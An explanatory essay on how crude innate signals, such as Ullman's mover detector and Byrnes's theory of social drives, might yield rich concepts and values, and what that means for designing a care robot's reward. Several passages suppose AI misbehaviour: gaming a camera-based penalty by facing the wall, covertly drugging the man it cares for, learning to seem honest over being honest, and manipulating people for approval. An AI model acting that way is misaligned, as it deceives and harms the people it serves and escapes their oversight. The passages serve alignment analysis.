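A computer model lets researchers see exactly what the inborn part contributes, which they can't do with chicks or babies. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), built a model that learned to find hands and judge where people were looking from videos in which neither was labelled. They chose these tasks because infants manage both in their first year, even though hands change shape constantly and the cues to gaze are subtle.

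The model's fixed signal was a detector for "movers", which are moving things that make a still object move or change when they touch it. The program divides each video frame into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and reports a mover when four things happen in a square:

1. Nothing changes for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the square and leaves it within a second.
3. The square is still again for at least two seconds.
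4. It looks different from before.

This happens when someone picks up a cup, for example. The rule contains no description of a hand, a person or an object.

Ullman and colleagues compared movers with other ways of finding hands. For each method, they counted how many of 2,500 image regions contained a hand.

| What picked the regions | Regions with a hand |
|---|---|
| Likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
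| Visually striking | 0.5% |
| Typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Strong motion of any kind | 16.8% |
| Movers | 64.7% |

These were the general methods of the time, and today's networks may well learn to recognise hands from video without a mover detector. But they would still need some signal to mark hands as important. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) makes this point about learning in general, noting that some statistically weak patterns matter greatly to the animal.

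The model then trained a standard image classifier on the mover regions, with nearby regions as examples of non-hands. About a third of the mover regions weren't hands, yet 97% of the classifier's detections were correct. One likely reason is that the hands resembled one another while the mistakes varied. But the classifier found only 2% of all the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something.

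The program then broadened its concept of a hand in two ways. It followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, which gave it pictures of the same hand in new shapes. It also learned where hands appear in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then use a familiar arm position to find a hand with an unfamiliar shape, and find new arm positions from hand shapes it already knew. After three rounds, the detector did nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had marked in the same videos.

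People usually look at an object as they reach for it, and the model used this to learn gaze direction. At each mover event, it located the person's face and stored its appearance with the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving closer matches more weight. On 807 images of people it hadn't trained on, its accuracy approached that of two human observers.

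Ullman and colleagues helped the model by giving it an existing face detector and an existing method for relating body parts, on the grounds that infants have similar abilities early on. The videos lasted about 65 minutes in total, and the gaze videos showed people moving objects on a table. The gaze test left out images where the face detector failed or where both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees. Even so, the result shows that a rule about changes in small squares of an image can lead to a usable concept of a hand.

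### Children who saw late

Harari and Ullman later helped test the model's account of gaze on children. In *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022) studied Ethiopian children who had been nearly blind from cataracts since infancy and had surgery at an average age of about eleven. Each child saw a face turn or shift its eyes to one side. A balloon then appeared on that side or the other, and the child touched it as fast as possible. The table shows how much faster the children were when the balloon appeared where the face was looking.

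| Group | Head turned | Eyes shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sight, shown blurred images | 42 ms | 52 ms |
| Surgery within months of birth | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| Surgery years later | 60 ms | 1.5 ms |

After surgery, the late-treated children followed heads but not eyes, although they could see well enough to tell when the eyes moved. In videos blurred like the children's sight before surgery, more than 60% of the movers the model detected were still real contacts between a hand and an object. The blur hid the eyes but left the direction of the head visible. Before surgery, the children could therefore have learned from movers where a head was pointing but not where the eyes were looking, which may explain why they later followed only heads.

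It is less clear why the children didn't learn to follow eyes afterwards. The inborn teaching signal may have stopped working by then, or they may have had little reason to learn, because heads and eyes usually point the same way. Zohary and colleagues note that an early stop could be useful. Once a child can recognise real hands, the noisy mover signal is a worse guide for further learning than the concept it produced. But if a fixed signal works only for a limited time, the concept may never include what the learner can't see during that time.

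### Fear of a spider nobody can see

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes explains how the kind of crude inborn signal that teaches the brain to recognise hands and gaze could also attach a reaction to a concept. His example is a person who gets nervous when someone mentions a spider behind her, though she can't see it.

The process starts with an inborn detector in the brainstem that responds to simple shapes and movements. It makes mistakes in both directions, since a centipede may set it off while a venomous spider that sits still may not. When it fires, her body becomes tense and alert. Her eyes turn to the spider, and her attention follows.

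The shift of attention determines what she learns. If she was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, then without that shift, a learning rule that linked the alarm to whatever was on her mind would make her afraid of Taylor Swift. She learns to fear the spider instead because the reflex first turns her thoughts to it.

A second circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, then learns which thoughts go with the alarm. A very simple version gives each concept a weight w and adds up the weights of the concepts that are active to get a prediction p. If d is 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it doesn't, each active concept's weight changes by

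½(d − p).

Suppose only the concept "spider" is active. The first sighting raises its weight from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. When a friend then says there is a spider behind her, the words activate the same concept, and the predictor outputs 0.875 even though the detector has not fired. In the last step of Byrnes's account, this output itself triggers the alarm.

The detector, the reflex, the learning rule and a connection from the predictor back to the alarm are fixed, and none of them needs a concept of a spider. The predictor finds the learned concept by its activity, wherever in the brain it has formed, which avoids Turner's problem of location.

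Byrnes is confident about the detector and the predictor, but less so about the role of attention. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk says the details of his theory are far from validated. It cites suggestive evidence from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of a learning centre. This would suit a brain with many separate predictors, but it doesn't show that they work as Byrnes describes. A comment on Turner's essay describes newer research suggesting that people have an inborn tendency to notice spider-like shapes rather than an inborn fear of them. They would then learn to fear spiders more easily than other things. On that view, too, a crude visual signal guides what people learn.

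### Why the fear lasts

Without the connection from the predictor back to the alarm, a critic that learns from the detector's penalties could still generalise from visible spiders to hidden ones, but Byrnes argues that the resulting fear would fade.

Suppose the only penalty comes from the detector, so the reward is −d. The critic at first gives a spider under the bed a value of −0.8 because it resembles one in plain view. But the detector doesn't fire for the hidden spider, so the reward is 0. If the critic moves its estimate halfway towards the reward each time, the estimate goes from −0.8 to −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. The critic learns to tell hidden spiders from visible ones, and its value for the hidden ones approaches 0.

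The easiest way for her to avoid the penalty would be to close her eyes, which would stop the detector from firing but leave the spider where it is. She would still be somewhat cautious if hidden spiders often came out or bit her.

Now suppose the predictor can also trigger the penalty, for example through the formula

reward = −max(d, p).

The hidden spider then carries a penalty of 0.875, so the critic keeps assigning it a negative value. Closing her eyes doesn't remove the penalty, because she still knows the spider is there. Byrnes calls this "generalisation upstream of the reward", because the extension from seen to unseen spiders happens before the brain computes the reward. The reward therefore supports the extension. If only the critic generalises, later rewards undo it.

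The predictor also has to keep what it has learned. If it treated the detector's lack of response to a hidden spider as a correction, its output would fall from 0.875 to 0.44 and then 0.22. Byrnes therefore suggests that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is in front of her, and otherwise keeps making predictions without changing. This falls between freezing the predictor and updating it constantly, both of which caused trouble for the kindness detector.

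A care robot could use the same arrangement. If its penalty for falls came only from the camera, it could reduce the penalty by facing the wall. If a learned predictor also fed into the reward, a thump and a cry from the next room would add to the penalty too. Designers could write the detector, the learning rule and the reward formula by hand, and learning would not change them. But p is the output of the learned predictor, so the reward would depend partly on something the designers had not written.

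### The wrong mother

A fixed signal can thus select a concept far richer than itself, but it may not select the one its designer had in mind. Goslings separated from their mother will imprint on boots and boxes. The learning still works in these cases, since a gosling that imprints on a box has an accurate concept of that particular box and follows it faithfully. The inborn signal picks out the mother only because she is normally the most conspicuous thing near a newly hatched gosling.

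A more specific signal helps. Chicks form a stronger preference for an object that suits their inborn biases, and *The power of innate* reports that once they prefer a lifelike object, it is hard to switch their preference to a less lifelike one. But chicks with no visual experience also approach a stuffed polecat, an animal that eats chickens, because it has eyes above a mouth.

The mover detector has a similar weakness, because it also responds when a rolling ball knocks another ball. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who often see a mechanical device moving objects will come to expect the same things of it as they do of hands. More video wouldn't correct this mistake, because it recurs in the same form and becomes part of the concept, rather than varying in ways that may cancel out over many examples. A care robot with this detector would watch its own gripper move cups all day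 and might well learn that the gripper is a hand.

People can discover such errors if they can recognise the intended concept themselves. Ullman and colleagues found that 97% of the first detections were correct by comparing them with hands that people had marked. Designers could check a robot's concept of a fall in the same way. If they know which objects would fool the detector, they could also control what the robot sees while it learns, much as a nest limits what a chick sees.

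## Do human social instincts show that a fixed reward can produce moral values?

Chicks, infants and the hand-finding program all learned about visible things, but grief and unfairness aren't visible in that way, and genes can't specify where in the brain a person will store the idea of either. Yet most people grow up to care whether others suffer and to get angry when someone is cheated. If inborn drives work like a fixed reward function, people are the best evidence that a few crude signals and years of learning can lead to moral values.

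Steven Byrnes hopes to apply this evidence to machines. He reasons that if people can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs presumably can too. How promising this is depends on which human features an AI would need, so he has tried to work out which parts of the human brain produce kindness, and how.

### Two subsystems

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with random connections and learns everything it knows. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that compute the inborn rewards. The steering subsystem corresponds roughly to LeCun's intrinsic cost, while the learning subsystem contains the world model and the critic.

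The steering subsystem has only a small set of its own signals, such as pain, body temperature, goosebumps and physiological arousal (how alert and keyed up the body is). It has no concept of a saxophone or a promise. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what that person sees or believes. Fear of an unseen spider already requires a learned predictor to connect a concept to one of these signals. Compassion is harder because the predictor has to indicate someone else's feeling in a system built to register one's own.

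Suppose the old man's daughter is visiting and sees him wince. Byrnes proposes roughly these steps:

1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people turn on a flag that means "thinking of a person". A learned predictor can also turn it on when nobody is there.
2. For a fraction of a second, the flag cuts off her attention to her own body. The part of her cortex that models feelings no longer has to match what she feels herself, so it settles on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about her father.
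3. A predictor that learned from her own pain responds to this state and signals displeasure.
4. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the signal as his displeasure and turns it into a reward or penalty for her.

The predictor learns only while she attends to her own body. If it also learned while she attended to her father, it would learn that his winces don't hurt her and stop responding to them. Byrnes calls the second step a "transient empathetic simulation", though he concedes that the name may be too grand for a learned association between her father and pain.

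Two more signals determine the size and sign of the reward. As a simplified formula,

reward = a × f × p.

Here p is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel, f runs from enemy (negative) to friend (positive), and a is the arousal the encounter produces, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. If the daughter's father is in pain (p = −0.8) and both f and a are 1, her reward is −0.8. If a stranger on a bus is in the same pain, with f = 0.2 and a = 0.3, her reward is only about −0.05. If an enemy is in the same pain, with f = −0.5 and a = 1, her reward is 0.4.

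### From approval to pride

The same circuit can also make people want to be liked. When her father looks her in the eye, a detector for eye contact turns on the flag at the moment when he is thinking about her. If he seems pleased, he is probably pleased with her, so her brain learns to value his good opinion as well as his happiness. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, names the four possible results:

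| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: she wants them to be happy | Approval reward: she wants them to like her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Because learned predictors feed into the reward, she can receive approval reward just by imagining how she looks to someone she admires. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a typical person might do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He equates the resulting feeling with pride. If her friends admire honesty, she feels a little pride whenever she pictures them watching her tell the truth.

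Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire walkers, he says he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. Among friends who admire readers, he says restlessness kept him from his book. He has the same two urges in both cases, but which one he wants to strengthen and which he wants to resist depends on what his friends admire. Over the years, the habit of explaining himself this way shapes what he considers his real self.

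Approval reward could also discourage the daughter from hiding the crushed tablet in her father's porridge. Sympathy would give her little reason to object, since he would eat his breakfast contentedly and stay healthy. But if she pictures his face on finding out, the thought itself carries a penalty, even if he never finds out. No sensor could detect the betrayal, and the inborn circuit has no built-in representation of betrayal. Bootstrapping needs results like this, in which a fixed rule and some learned predictors together respond to a wrong that leaves no visible trace.

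Justice is harder to explain. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that wanting approval may explain why people follow norms, but not why they began punishing those who break them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if others already understand it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that everyone first learns from ordinary conflicts that people get angry at what they think is bad. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister wants sushi, their parents will buy only one, and Alice gets angry with her sister for being in the way. After that, a girl who wants to impress an honest friend can do so by getting angry at a liar.

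This would explain punishment for wearing the wrong jeans just as well as punishment for fraud, so it doesn't show why people in so many places object to unequal shares or broken agreements in particular. Byrnes wants to explain the sense of fairness, but the circuits he has worked out cover compassion, spite and the wish to be admired or feared.

Others think pride has an inborn basis of its own. Daniel Sznycer and Leda Cosmides, whose research Estrada describes for the University of California, Santa Barbara, argue that it evolved as an internal reward for acts that others value, because people need to predict what will bring approval before they act. Byrnes explains the same foresight through imagined approval, without adding a circuit. Either way, pride has drawbacks as well as benefits. Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023), in *Pride*, treat it as the emotional foundation of attaining social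 rank, and people can gain rank in ways that have little to do with virtue.

### Evidence from mice and rats

Byrnes says he is less confident in the more specific parts of his theory. He considers the inborn detectors, the flag and the predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the brief loss of attention to one's own body, and calls the particular social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He still calls the theory "a sketch" in the title of the version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he posted in May 2026.

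Recent experiments support the general idea of inborn social drives in the hypothalamus. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with a cagemate afterwards, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. One group of hypothalamic neurons was active during isolation and another during reunion. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons with light in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the chamber where these neurons were activated, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant, like hunger.

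This is a drive for company with a set point, and mice satisfy it through touch. It has no term for how the other mouse feels, and Byrnes himself thinks loneliness depends on a separate circuit from sympathy. The results can also depend on how researchers disable the neurons. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025), temporarily silencing a group of neurons in the same region made isolated mice investigate others less, but destroying neurons in that group did not have this effect.

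Mice showed behaviour closer to sympathy in an experiment by Geng, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*. The researchers injected mice with a painful component of bee venom at the back of the neck, where they couldn't lick themselves. Their cagemates groomed them and licked the spot, but did so less if the injection included a local anaesthetic. Cagemates that could see and smell the injured mouse but not reach it had higher levels of a stress hormone than those that could groom it. The researchers traced the behaviour to a path from the hypothalamus through the amygdala to a region involved in reward. Destroying the amygdala neurons on this path reduced the care, and activating them made mice groom healthy cagemates too.

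Mice therefore seem to find another animal's pain distressing and caring for that animal rewarding. But activating the same neurons also produced licking movements in mice that were alone, so the path partly controls the action itself. The mice may also have responded directly to the sight, smell or sound of pain, without the brief reading of feelings that Byrnes proposes. He makes the same point about rats, which might simply find a happy squeak rewarding. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (2025) includes a similar caution about mice that appear to revive anaesthetised companions. A hormone that makes a mouse approach and investigate may be enough to explain this behaviour.

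A study of rats raises a problem for the friend-or-enemy signal. Byrnes cites earlier experiments in which rats released trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them, but the two rats could spend time together afterwards. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, used a divider to prevent this. Five of eight rats then regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger from an unfamiliar strain. None of another eight learned to open an empty trap. The rats in the earlier experiments may therefore have favoured friends because they wanted their company, rather than because only friends' distress bothered them. The groups were small, but 31 of another 56 rats also became regular helpers, in similar proportions for cagemates and strangers.

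### How much could learning do alone?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, gives inborn drives a smaller role. He argues that hunger, thirst and pain are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain. In his account, most learning comes from curiosity and from empowerment, a general drive to keep options open and control what happens next. Empowerment leads an infant to learn to control its limbs. The infant then finds that its parents' moods and beliefs determine much of what happens to it, and tries to influence them too. It comes to want status in this way, without needing a brain circuit specifically for status.

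Byrnes objects that curiosity needs an inborn pull towards people, since a curious person could otherwise spend their life studying the colours of pebbles. He also thinks genes affect how much people care about status, which would be odd if people cared about it only because they had learned that it is useful. Cannell answers that genes could produce such differences by changing the balance between curiosity and empowerment.

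They disagree less about compassion. Cannell accepts that altruism has some inborn circuitry, but says it relies heavily on a learned understanding of other minds and is probably more fragile than the general drives. Designers would then have less to write by hand and would rely more on learning.

Beren Millidge argues that even empathy needs no special circuit. In his account, which Byrnes discusses in *Against empathy-by-default*, a brain learns to predict reward from its own experiences, and the predictions carry over to other people because their situations resemble its own. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. So if seeing someone else burned never hurts the observer, the observer's empathy should fade, just as the fear of hidden spiders would if no predictor fed into the reward.

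One experiment offers Millidge some support. USC Dornsife reports that when researchers linked another person's joy to rewards for participants, the participants came to care about that person, and the effect outlasted the rewards. The result also fits Byrnes's suggestion that we come to treat people as friends when good things happen around them. But the effect may not last through years without reward.

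Shard theory, which Alex Turner developed with Quintin Pope, describes values as many learned urges, or shards, each active in certain situations. When something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. A child who gets a hug after sharing a toy may become more inclined to share when another child is near, and later come to think of herself as generous. On this view, a reward function helps shape a person's values but doesn't contain them. Her values also depend on what she was thinking when rewards arrived and on their order, so two people with the same inborn rewards can end up wanting different things.

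Culture and language could supply most of the moral content under any of these accounts. Byrnes's approval reward makes people want to do what their friends and idols admire, which might be honesty, ruthlessness or skateboarding. He notes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. The inborn reward provides the motive to follow some norm, and the people around the child determine which one.

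Byrnes tends to attribute personality differences more to genes than to upbringing, citing heritability research. That research can't show how much morality comes from culture, because it measures what makes people differ from one another. If everyone in a town learns from childhood that slavery is wrong, the lesson accounts for none of the differences between them, though a child born there three centuries earlier might have learned the opposite.

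Machines can already learn moral concepts from human writing without any social drives. But understanding what people call cruel doesn't guarantee caring about cruelty, since some people understand the concept perfectly well and aren't troubled by cruel acts.

### People who don't care

Byrnes suspects that many people whom psychiatrists would call sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal. In the formula, this would put a close to zero, so sympathy, shame and pride would all nearly vanish. Hunger and curiosity don't depend on a in the same way, so such a person could be as clever and ambitious as anyone else. Byrnes uses the lack of shame to explain why some of them readily try to get pity. Most people find it embarrassing to look pathetic, but someone without approval reward doesn't.

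If Byrnes is right, one wrong setting could remove most of a robot's moral motivation and leave its competence intact. A very high setting might not help either. He thinks that some autistic people have such strong arousal from eye contact that they find it overwhelming and avoid it, and so receive less approval reward. Rats also vary in whether they help others. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* (2025), the rats that helped interacted more with their companions and had higher activity of an oxytocin receptor gene in a region involved in reward.

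People with ordinary social drives can also switch them off. Sympathy makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer, so it rewards helping, but it also rewards looking away. Byrnes notes that a person can also decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, really doing fine, or not quite a person. In an experiment by Daryl Cameron and colleagues, participants dehumanised a stigmatised person when they expected empathy to be exhausting. The effect disappeared when the researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring and rewarding (University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort*). A care robot with a sympathy reward might similarly learn to stay in the kitchen while the old man it cares for is in pain.

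The circuit also doesn't settle who belongs in the moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings count. Inborn detectors reliably lead people to include their families and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about cases in between. For example, some care about bees and others regard them as little machines. Byrnes thinks a blog post or a friend's opinion can change their minds. A robot could also mistakenly include things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears, and devote itself to their welfare.

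A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned whether friend and enemy can be represented by a single number, since a person may feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes had answered a similar question about "frenemies" by saying that the number can flip quickly, depending on which aspect of the person one is thinking about. The soldier would then count as a friend while one is thinking about his pain, even though he is an enemy combatant. But this would also mean that anyone who controls how people think about a group can control whether they feel sympathy for it.

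### Too much sympathy, too much power

Designers could leave out spite by fixing f at a positive value, and Byrnes is inclined to do so. But he worries that an AI that lacks a human emotion might misread people who have it, so a little spite might be necessary, perhaps only during training. A more serious problem is that sympathy alone rewards pleasure regardless of what people want. Byrnes says sympathy gives us some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink without permission, and to put people into machines that simulate a happy life. In most people, approval reward outweighs this motivation.

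Whether approval would outweigh sympathy in a machine depends on the weight given to each. Suppose an evening at home gives the old man 3 units of pleasure and a drug gives him 10. He would approve of the evening (an approval score of 2) and be horrified by the drug (−8). With weight s on sympathy and w on approval, the evening scores 3s + 2w and the drug 10s − 8w. The robot doesn't drug him as long as s is less than about 1.4 times w. If a stronger drug gives him 100 units and horrifies him just as much, s has to be less than about a tenth of w.

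Byrnes argues that some strength of sympathy must lie between having no effect and overriding every other motive, though he admits that nobody knows where. The example suggests that the right strength would also depend on what the robot can do, so one that worked in testing could fail after the next advance in pharmacology. Byrnes also considers a slower failure, in which an AI that wants bliss and respects social norms shifts those norms until people accept the bliss.

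Approval reward has its own weakness, because it relies on people usually needing one another's goodwill and being able to catch one another misbehaving. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that Byrnes pictures getting caught when he is tempted to lie, but that a far more capable AI could find lies nobody could ever catch, so picturing that would not deter it. If the AI wanted admiration, it could also get more of it by altering people's brains than by deserving it.

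The optimist answers that fear of discovery doesn't explain Byrnes's own honesty. He dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He wants to be an honest person. People can also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could win over by manipulation. The pessimist replies that people without social contact, or with unchecked power over others, often do begin to behave strangely or badly.

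Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. There is little historical evidence about what that way is, since no person has ever had the advantage over others that he imagines for such an AI. A care robot in a flat would be much closer to a person's position, if the man's daughter and nurse check on it and can replace it. But an old man who depends on the robot for his meals and medicine may have very little power over it himself.

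### Transplanting the drives

Byrnes's 2026 plan would give an AI only versions of sympathy and approval reward. He doesn't want to copy all human instincts, because they include bloodlust and teenage angst, and they evolved in beings with human bodies who grow up at human speed in human cultures. The plan requires three ingredients.

| What the AI needs | How Byrnes might supply it | What training would produce |
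|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions that the reward function can read | Let the AI watch people, then find and label the concepts inside it | The concepts themselves |
| A habit of applying them to the people it notices | Copy the human attention mechanism, with ordinary detectors for faces and speech | The detectors |
| Sympathy and approval rewards that these thoughts trigger | Show it videos of people, then have people talk with it and react to its work | The predictors, and a classifier that picks whose approval counts |

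For the first ingredient, he also considers giving the AI its own emotions, so that it could recognise them in others as people do. He rejects writing the concepts by hand, because the AI would still have to learn the hard part, which is how an emotion relates to faces, voices and situations. Labelling learned concepts brings back the choice between freezing the labels and updating them. He also says nobody has a full working model of human emotions.

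The third ingredient lets designers choose whom the AI admires, but not what the AI will do to please that person. If an engineer called Hugh approves of honest answers, he will also approve of dishonest answers that he believes. Byrnes expects the AI to learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty, because coming across as honest predicts Hugh's reaction more directly.

Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AI already enjoys. He compares two men who become proud wine connoisseurs, one because his friends admire connoisseurs and the other because he loves wine. The second man gets excited when he meets people who know about wine, comes to admire them, and then takes pride in being like them. An AI that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things might likewise come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in telling people the truth. Byrnes thinks something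 like this happened to him, though he isn't sure of the mechanism. His pessimist finds it terrifying that anyone would rely on something so convoluted.

The AI he has in mind would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explains the options to people. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favourite because his other ideas seem worse to him. His pessimism comes partly from the scenario he assumes, in which one group has already built a powerful brain-like AI and others will follow within a year or two. Designers of care robots would have more time and lower stakes, but they would still need all three ingredients, and nobody has yet built any of them to the standard he describes.

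### The same drives, different values

The human case refutes a strong version of the dilemma. Crude inborn signals don't produce compassion by themselves, but with learning they can lead to it, even if they don't contain the concept. Designers therefore can't rule out a short fixed reward just because it has no terms for dignity or consent.

The human case supports the dilemma's other steps. In every account of human morality above, the rich part is learned. Even the theory that gives the fixed part the largest role includes learned predictors in the reward. They determine who counts as a person and who counts as a friend, and they predict what others would think. These predictors are often wrong, sometimes across whole societies. Slaveholders and abolitionists held opposing views of slavery despite having much the same hypothalamus. LeCun wanted a fixed module to prevent drift towards bad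 behaviour, but human drives have given people only weak protection against such drift. Laws, criticism and the need to get along with neighbours have probably done at least as much to prevent it.

The human example also makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we judge the result by our own values. Natural selection favoured inborn drives that led people to leave more descendants, but people with those drives invented contraception. An engineer who wrote a reward function to produce descendants would call that misgeneralisation. The designers of a care robot are in the engineer's position, because they need the robot to respect this man's refusals, and a different set of rich values wouldn't meet that need.

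Robot designers have an advantage over parents because they can raise the same robot a thousand times with different teachers and settings, compare the results, and discard the versions that misbehave, such as by hiding tablets in porridge. They would find it much harder to learn from these trials how a robot behaves once it no longer needs anyone's approval, because they can still switch it off in every trial.

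## Could a fixed objective point to human values, or leave them to people?

A fixed objective might refer to human values without spelling them out, much as a will can leave a house to "my eldest grandchild" and let the executor work out who that is. The designers could write a rule such as "do what the old man would want", and the robot would find out what that is. The rule wouldn't need a term for dignity or consent, but some part of the robot would still have to work out what the rule's words refer to.

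### A simulated person's verdict

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave it a precise form in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the definition roughly as follows:

1. Record detailed data about a real person.
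2. Find the simplest mathematical system that would match the data, and treat it as a virtual copy of the person.
3. Give the copy an enormous amount of computing power and let him make further copies of himself.
4. Let U be whatever value function he reports in the end.

The AI's objective is to maximise the expected value of U, so nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to compute. Mathematicians can still estimate that number well, and the hope is that a capable AI could estimate U. Christiano claims only that, as far as he knows, maximising U was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

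The blog post's objection is that the definition involves ethical choices that look technical. Designers must choose whose brain to copy, at what age, in what surroundings, and how long to let the copy think. They must also decide whether the copy gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about the hungry. According to the post, the copy might reach the same values from any reasonable starting point, but this is too uncertain to risk the future on.

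Christiano later also worried that an AI could be capable enough to gain power but still unable to reason about such an abstract definition. His other new worry was that the virtual people would live in conditions so unlike ours that they might reach conclusions real people would reject. His later version relies instead on what people would say in futures that the AI could bring about.

The formula for U can't change, but the AI would act on a learned estimate of it. No sensor measures the true value, so nothing in the AI's experience directly corrects a bad estimate. In LeCun's design, by contrast, training compares the critic's predictions with recorded costs.

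Byrnes doubts that anyone could install such a goal in a brain-like AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he doesn't know how to take a complicated goal stated in ordinary language, such as what an idealised version of us would want, and make it the AI's motive. He thinks he could install only goals that are simple or concrete, come with an immediate check, or concern people's feelings.

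### Preferences the robot has to infer

An assistance game uses the real person instead of a simulated one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the idea with colleagues and made it central to his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The person and the robot share one reward function, R(s, a; θ), where s is the situation, a is what the two of them do, and θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot maximises the usual expected sum of rewards, averaged over what θ might be, given everything it has seen the person do.

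Suppose the old man hesitates over his pill, and the robot estimates an 80% chance that he wants it. Giving him the pill is worth 10 if he wants it and −30 if he doesn't, and asking him subtracts 1. Giving it to him without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Asking first and respecting his answer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average, so the robot asks, although nobody wrote a rule about asking.

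The robot asks because it is uncertain. Once it puts the chance above about 97%, asking does more harm than good, so it stops asking. If it became that confident by mistake, the objective no longer protects him.

Treating what people say as evidence removes one incentive to cheat. *Superintelligence 21* describes an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". An ordinary reinforcement learner might try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible. An AI that treats the word as evidence of something hidden gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying it, because the trick makes the word less reliable evidence.

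A reader objected that because calling an action friendly also makes it a positive example, an AI could conclude that it should force its owner to say the word. The reply was that this depends on what the AI assumes the word is evidence of. If it assumes that the owner says "friendly" because the action already has some valuable property, forcing him to say it won't create that property. The designers have to supply this assumption, or the AI has to learn it.

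### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function specifies what he wants, and the planner, which includes all his biases and lapses, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

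Suppose the old man takes his pill on weekdays and skips it at weekends. Many pairs fit this exactly.

| What he wants | How he turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| To take the pill every day | Sensibly, but he forgets when the nurse isn't there |
| To do precisely what he does | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By habits that ignore his wants |
| To avoid the pill every day | Backwards, with the same lapses at weekends |

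Every row predicts the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer won't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their result holds even if the robot can predict everything he will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right pair by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well. Any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and the second and third rows contain little else. The first row, which most people would consider the right one, also has to separate his wishes from his forgetfulness, so it probably takes a longer program. The fourth row reverses both parts of the first, which adds only a few symbols. Someone could contrive a programming language in which the right answer is the shortest, but the argument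 holds for reasonable languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. Designers can write some of these by hand. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where a higher β gives fewer mistakes. This assumption fits on one line, but it treats mistakes as random. If the man forgets his pill every weekend, the robot will conclude he doesn't want it at weekends.

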